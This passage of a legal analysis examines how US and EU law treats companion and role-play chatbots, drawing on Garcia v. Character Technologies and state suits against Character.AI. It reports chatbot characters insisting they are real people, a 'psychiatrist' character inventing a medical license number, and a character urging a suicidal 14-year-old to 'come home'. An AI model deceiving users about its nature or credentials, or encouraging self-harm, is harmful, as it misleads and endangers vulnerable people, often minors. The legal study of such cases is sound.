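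The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads the definition the same way. It concludes that, unless an exemption applies, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether the law covers it, and that the law will probably cover more chatbots as the technology improves. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot may already be covered, because the law exempts bots that people use *only* for customer service, productivity and a few similar tasks, and few people use these assistants only for those.

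In 2026 the California Broadband & Video Association opposed another chatbot bill because the bill borrowed this definition, which the group considers too broad, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The association prefers New York's definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that New York's 2025 law refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and to start conversations unprompted. California's definition is slightly broader because it doesn't mention these features. The complaint has some merit, because a company can check whether its chatbot stores old conversations far more easily than it can judge whether the chatbot is "capable of meeting" anyone's social needs.

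The duties that come with the definition are fairly light:

- If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must give a clear notice that it is not one.
- The company must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI, repeat this with a reminder to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in such conduct.
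- It must warn everyone that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

From July 1, 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone who suffers an injury because a company broke the law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

A fiction label can still help a company meet the first duty, since a clear enough notice may keep a reasonable person from being misled. But the label doesn't change the suicide protocol requirement. A user can know that a character is invented and still tell it that she wants to die, and California requires the company to respond to her whatever she believes about the character.

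The California bill imposes no duty to test a chatbot before release and no general duty of accuracy. An earlier version required outside audits. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill lost some of its support because the legislature replaced those audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games.

### The exemption for video games

The video-game exemption in California's law is the closest equivalent to New York's exception for shows, but it has conditions. The bot must be a feature of a video game, and its replies must be limited to the game. It must also be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to "maintain a dialogue on other topics unrelated to the video game".

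California law exempts an innkeeper character in a fantasy game if all he can talk about is the price of a room. If a player types that he can't see the point of living and the innkeeper discusses it with him, the company has probably lost the exemption, even if the innkeeper stays in character.

A company might also worry that if the innkeeper does the right thing and gives the number of a crisis line, this counts as discussing self-harm. The safer design may be for the game itself to show the number, outside the conversation. It will also be hard for a thoughtful game about grief or depression, the sort people cite when defending fiction, to qualify if its characters generate their own lines about the subject.

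"Cannot" is a hard standard for chatbots to meet, because players are good at talking them out of their restrictions. The law also defines a video game using the phrase "electronic amusement device", which sounds more like an arcade cabinet than a phone app. Still, unlike a disclaimer, the exemption tries to stop a game character from giving the kinds of advice that a user in trouble would be most likely to rely on.

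### Adam's Law

In September 2026 California added to these duties with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which OpenAI supported. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. The law limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents.

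SB 243's protections for minors had depended on what a company knew about a user's age, which gave companies a reason not to find out. The new law requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). A platform that describes itself as fiction for adults must still check ages or give every user those protections.

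The bill's title on LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) page lists a new chapter and an amendment to SB 243's section on duties, but no amendment to SB 243's section on definitions, so that law's exemption for games seems to have survived. The case behind Adam's Law involved a general assistant, which somewhat supports the legislature's decision to look at what a chatbot can do.

### Fiction under the EU's AI Act

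The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes a limited allowance for fiction. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, meaning realistic but false pictures, sound or video of people, places or events, must disclose that the material is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, disclosure is still required but can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the work. For example, a studio that uses a deepfake of a dead prime minister in a comedy doesn't have to put a warning over the image.

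Even then, the studio must disclose something. The allowance depends on what the audience can see for itself, so a company cannot get it just by calling a video fiction in its terms of service.

A separate duty requires companies to design chatbots and other AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. The allowance for fictional works does not apply to this duty. A company could argue that it is obvious to users of a role-play site that they are talking to AI, and for most users it might be right. The argument is weaker for Character.AI, whose help center had a page for users who suspected that a real person was typing.

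Both duties have applied since August 2, 2026, and concern only what users know about the source of the words. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation, in force since February 2, 2025, deals more directly with what a system does. It forbids AI systems that use deceptive techniques, or exploit weaknesses due to someone's age or disability, to distort people's behavior in ways that cause significant harm. The ban has no exception for fiction, but such distortion would be hard to prove in a long, friendly conversation.

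### Psychological harm under the EU's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and counts medically recognized damage to psychological health as an injury. A depressive illness that followed a change in a chatbot's personality might qualify if the user could show that a defect in the software caused it, but ordinary sadness would not.

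The directive imposes strict product liability. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how the company presents the product, so an entertainment label could have some effect. They also have to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and the needs of its intended users. A company that makes companions for lonely people would have difficulty arguing that it could not foresee users becoming attached to them.

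Disclaimers have less effect under the directive than in Microsoft's or Character.AI's terms. According to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, so a $100 cap in its terms of service would not limit that person's claim.

It is harder to tell whether the directive covers what a chatbot says. Under its preamble, information is not a product, and the rules should not cover the content of media files or e-books. A company could therefore argue that a character's reply is content, like a page of a novel. The injured user would answer that an author wrote the page, whereas the software, which is the product, generated the reply. The user's argument seems stronger, because otherwise the directive would cover chatbots only for faults unrelated to what they say.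 Courts have not yet decided the question.

### One chatbot under six sets of rules

Suppose Juniper's maker offers her in four ways without changing her code: as a character in a sailing game, a friend who is always available, a coach who helps people manage stress, and a therapist who treats depression. In every version she remembers her users and will talk about anything. The table gives the most likely result under each set of rules, though a regulator or court could disagree with several of these results.

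| Rules | Game character | Companion | Wellness coach | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Probably not a device | Probably not a device, but known medical use could be evidence against the maker | Wellness product if low-risk; no review | Medical device; review before sale likely |
| EU device law | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device | Medical device |
| Illinois and Nevada therapy bans | Do not apply, unless she poses as a professional | Probably do not apply, unless she poses as a professional | Probably do not apply, though Illinois's word "improve" leaves doubt | Both states forbid it as a stand-alone service |
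| California's SB 243 | Applies, unless the maker confines her to the game and blocks the listed topics | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| EU AI Act's duty to identify AI | Applies, unless it is obvious | Applies, unless it is obvious | Applies, unless it is obvious | Applies, unless it is obvious |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies; the game setting affects what safety people can expect | Applies; attachment is foreseeable | Applies; the health claims raise expectations | Applies; expectations are highest |

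The rules that depend on purpose are stricter than those that apply to every version. As a therapist, Juniper needs clinical evidence in the US and is banned in Illinois and Nevada. The rules that apply to every version require notices and a suicide protocol, or provide compensation after harm. The company can therefore release Juniper as a companion without any outside check on how she responds to a user in crisis.

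This pattern is reasonable to defend because a law that covers almost every chatbot has to be light to avoid burdening many harmless ones, and clinical trials are expensive enough that regulators should save them for products that promise to treat illness. The defense is strongest when people use a product roughly as its maker describes it, so it is weaker for companion chatbots, where the maker can delete "treats depression" from the website while depressed people keep using the same chatbot.

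The game column is the exception. For Juniper to be exempt from SB 243, her maker would have to stop her from discussing mental health or anything beyond the game, which would make her a different chatbot and probably a poor companion.

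## Injury lawsuits in which companies defend chatbot output as expression

The EU's directive leaves open whether companies are liable for harmful words as they are for harmful objects. American judges have faced that question for decades and have usually refused to hold authors, musicians, film studios and game makers liable for what audiences did with their ideas. In 2025, Character.AI asked a federal judge in Florida to give its chatbots' output the same protection, after Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III.

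### The older rule for books, songs and games

The best-known case concerns a reference book, *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Two people went foraging with it in 1988, ate mushrooms it identified as safe, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants, according to *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), an essay from the free-speech group FIRE. They sued the publisher and lost in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 1991).

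The judges said that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas are not. Strict product liability makes sense for a car because the buyer can't inspect the accelerator, while the manufacturer can, and can also insure against its failure. The judges thought this reasoning applied only to "the tangible world". They also worried that such liability would make authors avoid any subject that might get a reader hurt, such as cutting trees or keeping bees. They rejected the claim that the publisher had been careless too, because publishers have no duty to check whether their authors are right.

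In *Winter*, two readers relied completely on an encyclopedia's assertion that certain mushrooms were edible. The publisher still won, because the judges feared what liability would do to other books. This suggests that fiction doesn't get lighter rules only because nobody asserts it or relies on it. A chatbot company that defends its output as expression therefore doesn't strictly need to call it fiction.

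In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (California Court of Appeals, 1988), the parents of John McCollum, a 19-year-old who had died by suicide, sued Ozzy Osbourne and the record company over the song "Suicide Solution". CBS's lawyers told the trial judge that Osbourne was no more responsible for listeners' responses than Shakespeare was for Hamlet's soliloquy, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The appeals court ruled against the parents. It accepted that a song might badly affect some "emotionally troubled individuals", but it would not require performers to limit their work for that reason. It reasoned that artists could otherwise safely offer only what suited the broadest public taste.

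In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the plaintiffs claimed that video games, films and internet material had caused a consumer to kill people. The Sixth Circuit distinguished the physical medium from the ideas it communicates, and held that the ideas were not products. Under this reasoning, a cassette is defective if it catches fire, but not because the film on it is cruel.

A case about *Dungeons & Dragons* comes closest to the chatbot suits, because the game also involves role-play. Sheila Watters sued its maker, TSR, over her son's suicide, arguing that he had become so absorbed in the game that he could no longer separate its fantasies from reality. The Sixth Circuit ruled for TSR. It feared that the only practicable way to keep the game from every "mentally fragile" player would be to stop selling it.

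That last argument depends on what a maker can do. TSR sold the same game to everyone and couldn't know who was playing. A chatbot company's software receives every message as the user sends it, and the company can check ages, limit hours or interrupt the story. Character.AI eventually closed open-ended chat to minors while continuing to serve adults. Tone replies that an AI developer, unlike a newspaper, can't read each sentence before publishing it, so a developer who fears lawsuits will use blunt measures that close off whole subjects. The ban on open-ended chat for minors was also a blunt measure.

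The older rule also has exceptions. Courts have let claims proceed against a magazine that ran a "gun for hire" advertisement and against the publisher of a detailed manual for hit men, though free-speech advocates dispute both decisions.

### The death of Sewell Setzer

The facts come from Garcia's complaint, as Judge Anne Conway summarized them in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). No court has tested them against evidence.

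Sewell was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI on April 14, 2023. He talked mostly with Daenerys and Rhaenyra Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*, but also with other characters, including a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioral therapy). He played under invented names, including Daenero and Jaeden, and some of the conversations were sexual.

Garcia alleged that he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, quit the junior varsity basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. He wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with the Daenerys character and couldn't go a day without her, and that they would both "get really depressed and go crazy" when they were apart. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI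 and blamed social media.

In one conversation Sewell told Daenerys that he would keep living and try to get back to her. The character asked him to stay faithful and not to entertain the romantic interest of other women.

On February 23, 2024, his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He found it five days later and wrote to Daenerys that he would come home to her. The character asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what she would say if he could come home right now, and the reply was "please do my sweet king". He died by suicide soon afterwards. (Conway's order misprints the year as 2025.)

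In a fantasy novel, that exchange would contain no false statement and no advice, only a queen asking her lover to come home. The first assumption behind lighter rules for fiction, that the speaker asserts nothing, arguably held to the end. If Garcia's account is right, the second assumption failed. The journal suggests that Sewell knew he was dealing with a character and still believed that it missed him.

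### How the company defended itself

Character.AI based its defense on the First Amendment rather than Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Many internet companies would have begun with Section 230, but that defense does not work for AI companies in wrongful-death cases, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

*Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the company's motion to dismiss the suit. The company mainly argued that Garcia was attacking expressive content, which the First Amendment presumptively protects from injury claims. It added that its users have a right to receive that content, and that a ruling for Garcia would make the characters less engaging and frighten other AI companies. Finally, it argued that product liability does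 not apply to a service or to intangible ideas.

Calvert points out that an argument from users' rights lets a court avoid the question of whether the chatbot or its creators are speaking. Eric Goldman, a law professor and a severe critic of the resulting order, remarks in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on his blog that the defendants seemed to be talking in the passive voice, as if content somehow gets created and the listener has a right to it. The argument also let the company avoid claiming to be the publisher, so it could still deny being one if somebody later sued it for defamation. Goldman thinks the company gave up some of its strongest arguments by doing this.

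In a legal brief, the company argued that its output was speech by comparing a conversation with one of its characters to an encounter with a non-player character in a video game, such as an innkeeper whose lines the game supplies. This argument resembles Shazeer's comic book comparison. The company also compared its service to talking with other people on social media. The two comparisons conflict, because a person on social media usually means something by what they say, while the innkeeper does not.

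### What Conway decided

A motion to dismiss comes before the two sides exchange most of their evidence. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they plausibly describe a legal wrong. If they do, the case continues, and the plaintiff still has to prove them. Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death, and her order does not bind other courts.

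Conway ruled on May 21, 2025. Character.AI won the first step of its First Amendment argument when she found that it could argue for its users' rights. The Supreme Court had once let a beer seller do the same for young men whom the law barred from buying beer.

Conway then asked whether those users had received any speech. She wrote that the company's lawyers "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot). The Supreme Court had protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. Conway wanted to know how a chatbot resembled games in that respect, because resembling them in other ways wasn't enough.

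Conway looked to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about how social media companies select and remove posts. Barrett suggested that a company that writes an algorithm to remove posts with a certain view is carrying out a human choice about expression. She thought it might be different if the owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and left it to work out which ones those were. Conway found that Character.AI's output looked more like this second case, and concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She did not rule that the output isn't speech, so the company could have tried again with evidence.

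Conway let most of the suit go ahead, including the claims for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact.

Some claims against Google also survived. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI began at Google, where employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". People are used to assuming that someone is accountable for what a sentence says, and the employees thought users would assume the same about a chatbot. If they were right, many users will take what the characters say as assertions even if the company declares that it isn't.

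### Defects in the app and ideas within it

Florida's courts had not settled whether software like Character.AI is a product. Conway drew on a Florida case in which a person struck by a Lyft driver sued Lyft, claiming that its app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned the app itself and not the ideas in it. Conway likewise wrote that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where they arise from ideas or expressions within the app.

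Garcia had complained about both expression and design. Her complaints about the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide concerned expression. Conway classified four other complaints as being about design: the company did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems, did not let them exclude indecent content, and programmed characters with human mannerisms. She reasoned that even if the conversations themselves harmed Sewell, they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

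Goldman calls this distinction "completely nonsensical". In his view, designing an app is a form of expression, and nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argued that an app can't be defective for failing to check ages, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring such checks online. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify their visitors' ages.

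One test of the distinction is whether the company could fix each alleged defect without changing any sentence a character writes. It could check ages and add a reporting button without changing what Daenerys says. A filter for indecent content is harder to classify, because it blocks the character's messages to some users but not to others. The mannerisms fail the test because they are part of the text. Garcia's examples were stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm" and "Heh", which novelists also use to make a character sound nervous. The animated dots that make a character seem to be typing are different, because they are part of the messaging window. Goldman is right about the mannerisms but seems to be wrong about the age checks.

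That is a problem for Garcia, because her theory relied most on the mannerisms. She argued that the characters' human manner led Sewell to give their words too much meaning, which the lack of a reporting button does much less to explain.

Conway's statement about what made the conversations possible is also too broad. A bookseller who doesn't check ages makes it possible for a child to read a disturbing novel, but courts don't treat the novel as a defective product for that reason. After the series *13 Reasons Why* appeared, a family sued Netflix over a girl's suicide and similarly argued that the fault lay in the algorithm that recommended the show. The court answered, in a line that Tone quotes, "Without the content, there would be no claim."

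The distinction also has defenders on the free-speech side. Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, a commentary from May 2025, criticizes Conway's doubts that the output is speech but agrees with her treatment of the product claims. If the case is confined to age checks and content controls, the jury doesn't have to judge what the Daenerys chatbot wrote. The commentary also points out that Conway referred to the "expressions" within the app after declining to call the output speech.

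Other courts disagree about how broadly the distinction applies. A federal court in California treated some functions of social media platforms as comparable to physical goods, while a California state court found that Facebook was closer to a service.

### Characters that claimed to be people or therapists

Garcia also sued under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices. She alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when asked, and that others were labeled "Psychologist" or "Therapist", with descriptions of the treatments they specialized in. Conway accepted both as adequate allegations of deception.

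A plaintiff must also show that the deception caused harm. Garcia had alleged that Sewell believed Daenerys was real, but not specifically that he believed his therapist characters were licensed. Conway therefore let the deception claim proceed because of the characters' human-like design, and gave little weight to their false credentials.

Goldman argues that none of this is deceptive marketing, because a character's insistence that she is real is part of the content and the therapist labels sound "more like gameplay than the marketing of licensed services". The entertainment label is most persuasive here, since a boy who talks to a dragon queen and a therapist in the same app may understand that neither exists. Garcia's complaint did not claim that the boy thought the therapist was licensed. Even so, he might do what the therapist suggests, just as people often take advice from unlicensed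 friends.

The characters' claim to be real is harder to excuse as gameplay. Someone who doubts an actor's claim to be the king of Denmark can ask him after the play, but a Character.AI user had to ask in the same chat, where, by Garcia's account, many of the characters answered that they were real. The only thing on the screen outside the fiction was the company's reminder that everything characters say is made up. Conway did not mention that reminder when she ruled on the deception claim. At trial it would probably have been the company's best evidence, and a jury would have had to decide whether a 14-year-old in love was likely to believe the reminder or the character.

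Conway's ruling on the duty to warn shows another limit of such notices. Under Florida law, a plaintiff who never read a product's warning can't win by arguing that it was inadequate. The company's founders argued that Garcia had given no sign that she read warnings or monitored her son's use of technology. Conway ruled that Garcia didn't have to show this at that stage, since she had alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known its dangers. Goldman wonders how Garcia, who was not the user, would have seen a warning. The same question applies to the fiction notice, since a line in the chat window telling the user that the queen is invented doesn't warn his mother how attached to the queen he may become.

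### Whether the output is speech

Conway's doubts about whether chatbot output is speech drew the strongest criticism. Goldman replied that stringing words together is "literally the definition of 'speech'", and that a court may ask whose speech it is but not whether it is speech.

In a brief supporting the company's request for an immediate appeal, FIRE (2025) argued that a chatbot's output is a collaboration between its developers and the user. Developers choose a model's training material, then train it further to produce the kind of replies they want, and the user shapes each reply by writing prompts. FIRE compared talking to the Daenerys character to reading choose-your-own-adventure fan fiction or talking to an actor dressed as her. It also warned that if AI output isn't speech, a legislature could forbid chatbots to criticize officials. And it pointed out that people have sued AI companies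 for defamation, as in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which would make no sense if chatbots produced no statements.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), also by Calvert, objects to the use of Barrett's opinion. Barrett was writing about companies that select or remove other people's posts, and asked whether a human had made the choice. Garcia's case was about newly generated text and the rights of the people who read it, so it is odd to make those rights depend on an editor's intentions. Barrett also wrote only for herself and, as FIRE notes, suggested only that the answer "might" be different.

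Garcia's lawyers had argued that speech requires someone who intends to express something, and that a language model intends nothing. Conway agreed with the company that this test comes from cases about conduct, such as burning a flag, but she still required that speech be expressive. The argument continues outside court. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* bases it on a 2021 article by Emily Bender and colleagues, who described language models as stitching together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. The column reports that Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project brought Garcia's suit, is among the lawyers who think the output should not count as protected speech.

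Each side's position is in tension with something else it said. Garcia argued that nobody speaks through the characters, yet in her deception claim she treats their statements as lies, and FIRE found a passage in her complaint where she blames the defendants' "words, what they said to Sewell". Character.AI told users not to treat its characters' statements as fact, then told the court that users have a constitutional right to hear them. The company's two statements are at least consistent, because the First Amendment protects a novel for what it expresses even though the novel asserts nothing as fact.

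A month before Conway's order, a federal court in Illinois reached nearly the opposite result in *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*. The plaintiffs claimed that the game platform Roblox was addictive. The court replied that "addictive" seemed to be another way of calling Roblox's interactive features engaging, and that expression doesn't lose protection because it has a strong effect. It also rejected the argument that the companies could have fixed the harmful features without changing any content. A law against ending chapters on cliffhangers would likewise affect a book's content. Conway did not discuss the ruling, which did not bind her.

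*Angelilli* is a serious obstacle for claims like Garcia's, but part of its reasoning may not apply to them. The Illinois court applied the First Amendment because the algorithms had produced words and images that their human creators intended, and it noted that "we do not yet live in a science-fiction dystopia" in which computers give orders on their own initiative. Nobody at Character.AI intended the sentence about the sweet king or knew of it when it appeared. FIRE would answer that the company intended replies of that general kind. That seems true, but it may help Garcia more than the company, because a company that intends its characters to behave like devoted lovers can more easily foresee that a lonely teenager will take one seriously.

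The critics have the better argument on whether chatbot output is speech. Sentences that a person reads and understands are speech in any ordinary sense, and a doctrine that says otherwise would leave political and scientific answers unprotected along with fictional dialogue. But that doesn't mean the company should win. A psychiatrist's advice consists entirely of words, and a patient can still sue over it because the psychiatrist has a special relationship with that patient. Tone accepts this but proposes that courts treat a chatbot as a stranger. His model is a 1959 Pennsylvania case in which a man drowned after another man taunted him into jumping into a trench full of water. The court held that the man who taunted him owed no duty to "an adult in full possession of all his mental faculties".

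The comparison to a stranger is reasonable for a user who asks a general assistant about a leaking roof, but it fits Sewell poorly because he was 14 and had been talking to the character for months. Companion chatbots are designed to become familiar to their users.

### The settlements and the cases that followed

No appeals court ruled on the order. On January 7, 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. ABC17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The agreements were "in principle", and their terms were not disclosed. According to Fortune (2026), the filings contained no admission of liability.

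The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court later extended the deadline, according to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*, a university paper written before the settlement was final. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the prospect of a grieving mother testifying, so the agreements are poor evidence of what a jury or appeals court would have decided.

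They removed the best chance of an early answer on whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review found that courts had still given no definitive guidance on the question. Many other cases might provide it. By August, one tracker counted nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers, and several states have sued Character.AI as well.

Courts have so far ruled mostly on questions other than whether chatbot output is expression. In April 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco let a suit proceed against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The judge decided only that the case need not wait for a similar one in state court, according to Courthouse News. In July a judge refused to dismiss a defamation suit against Google over false statements by its AI, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend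 Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports.

The free-speech defense has come up again in a suit by a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. The widow has told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

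ChatGPT is a general assistant, and OpenAI does not sell it as fiction. If the expression defense succeeds for ChatGPT, it will be because the court relies on *Winter*, the mushroom guide case. Companies sued over a chatbot's output will then have less need to call the chatbot fiction.

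## State enforcement and the limits of disclaimers

A state that can prove a company made misleading commercial claims to its customers may not have to settle whether a chatbot's words are speech, because the First Amendment gives such claims little protection. The fiction notice matters in these cases because the company can answer that it told everyone the characters were made up.

### How regulators judge a disclaimer

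The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency in the US, explained its test for deception in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983). A company deceives people if something it says, does or leaves out is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. Most states have similar statutes, though their courts don't always follow the FTC's reading.

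The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it gives customers. A correction in small print may not be enough to fix a false headline, because many reasonable people read only the headline. A company can break the rule by misleading a significant minority of reasonable customers. If it aims a product at a particular group, such as children, the agency considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand the message.

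The agency's 2013 guidance on online advertising, *.com Disclosures*, adds that a disclosure can qualify a claim but cannot correct a false one. Juniper's maker may advertise that she is available all night and disclose that she goes offline for an hour's maintenance, but it may not advertise her as a registered nurse and disclose that she isn't one.

The test also protects companies from unreasonable readings of their claims. In the 1983 statement, the FTC repeated an example from an older case, that a few misguided souls may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but bakers don't have to account for that belief. Likewise, a poster for a hospital drama can call its hero a brilliant surgeon without a notice, because the poster is clearly advertising a drama.

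A fiction notice works best when everything else customers see is consistent with it, but that is also when they need it least. On a companion chatbot, the notice stays the same while the character keeps sending new messages, some of which may contradict it.

A character's lines may not count as the company's claims, though. Eric Goldman objected to Megan Garcia's deception claim, arguing that such lines are content and not marketing. Pennsylvania avoided the problem by suing under a law that does not require anyone to have believed the character. Kentucky relied heavily on the company's and its executives' own statements.

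### Emilie's medical license

An investigator for the Pennsylvania Department of State in Harrisburg opened a free Character.AI account with his government email address. He created a character to represent himself, searched the site for "psychiatry" and got many results. He chose a character named Emilie, a doctor of psychiatry.

He told Emilie that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. She mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if she could assess whether medication might help, she said that technically she could, because it was "within my remit as a Doctor". She said she had gone to medical school at Imperial College London, had practiced for seven years and was registered in Britain as a specialist in psychiatry.

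He then asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania. Emilie said that she was, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia" and gave her license number as PS306189. According to the state, that is not a valid Pennsylvania medical license number.

The state doesn't say how many people took part in Emilie's roughly 45,500 interactions or how many asked about her license. A few devoted users could account for many of the interactions, but the total suggests that the investigator had found a character other people used.

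Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practice medicine, purport to practice it, or "hold forth" as authorized to practice it, for example by using a doctor's title. A state asking a court to stop such conduct does not have to show that it injured anyone. Patients often can't tell a competent psychiatrist from a fraud until the treatment has failed, so the state checks credentials before anyone sees a patient. Waiting for an injury would leave the first victim unprotected. The state also isn't asking for damages, so the court has no loss to measure.

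This means Pennsylvania has much less to prove than Garcia did. The state doesn't have to show that any user followed Emilie's advice, or that the investigator believed her, which he presumably didn't.

Character.AI replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer. In a deception case, the disclaimer would count as part of the overall impression. Its effect here is less clear, because the passages of the Act that the state relies on make no exception for people who post one. For example, someone who put up a sign saying "not a real doctor" and then treated patients would still be practicing medicine.

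But the company could argue that nobody was holding forth as a doctor. An actress who says on stage that she is a licensed psychiatrist isn't telling the audience that she can treat them. The investigator had also created a character of his own, so the company might say that he was taking part in the scene.

The comparison with the stage is weakest where Emilie offers an assessment, because an actress doesn't ask an audience member about his mood and offer him an appointment. Emilie's claim about Pennsylvania also answered a question about a real licensing system, and a troubled user might well ask that question before trusting her.

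The company may have a stronger defense in disputing who held themselves out as a doctor, because the Act refers to persons and Emilie isn't one. The state argues that the company practices medicine by allowing its character to pose as a doctor, but it does not say who created Emilie. If a user gave her the title, the company can blame that user for the description. It will have more difficulty disowning the license number, which its own software generated.

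When it announced the suit, Governor Josh Shapiro's administration said it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. It called the suit the first enforcement action from the department's investigation of companion bots. The department has set up a 12-member task force on such cases, and residents can report a chatbot by form, hotline or email.

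Even a complete victory for the state might change little for most users. If the company removed the medical titles and stopped its characters from claiming licenses, Emilie could perhaps return as a kind friend who knows a lot about depression. The Act would still forbid the character from practicing medicine, but the state would have to show that a friendly conversation about sadness counts as medical practice, which is much harder than showing that a license number is false.

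### What Kentucky says the company knew

Kentucky sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first that a state had brought over harm from a chatbot. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names the company and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants. Its claims about what they knew and did are allegations.

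Kentucky treats the entertainment label as part of the deception. It alleges that the company marketed Character.AI as a harmless product for interactive entertainment when it was dangerous. "Harmless" is the state's word. The state agrees that the company designed the product for entertainment, not factual accuracy. A court may therefore have to decide whether calling a product entertainment also implies that it is safe. Customers often assume that it does, just as roller coaster passengers expect the ride to have been inspected.

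Kentucky also quotes more direct promises. In early 2024 the company said on its safety page that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". In October 2025 its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, spoke of the need to keep building "the safest AI platform on the planet for entertainment purposes". A court might dismiss Anand's remark as a boast that nobody takes literally. The statement on the safety page is more specific, although the company can argue that "should" expresses an aim rather than a guarantee.

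A fiction notice does not correct either statement, because it covers only whether what the characters say is true. A father who reads that everything they say is made up still doesn't know whether one of them will encourage his daughter to stop eating, and he might even find the notice reassuring.

In January 2023, Shazeer said that Character.AI would be very "helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". Eight months later, Andreessen Horowitz published the interview in which he called an AI friend "just entertainment". Depressed people are unlikely to get much help from something they don't rely on. Kentucky lists the January remark among the company's assurances of safety, but it is better evidence that the company expected users to rely on the product emotionally.

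Kentucky cites the founders' work at Google as evidence of what they knew before launching Character.AI. Both men worked on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google kept from the public, citing safety and ethics concerns. De Freitas had earlier helped create Meena, another model that Google declined to release. Kentucky alleges that both founders endorsed minimal safety objectives in a February 2022 research paper on LaMDA, then launched Character.AI on September 16 of that year without finishing the work needed to meet them. The state also quotes Shazeer as saying the plan was to build the product and "launch as fast as we can".

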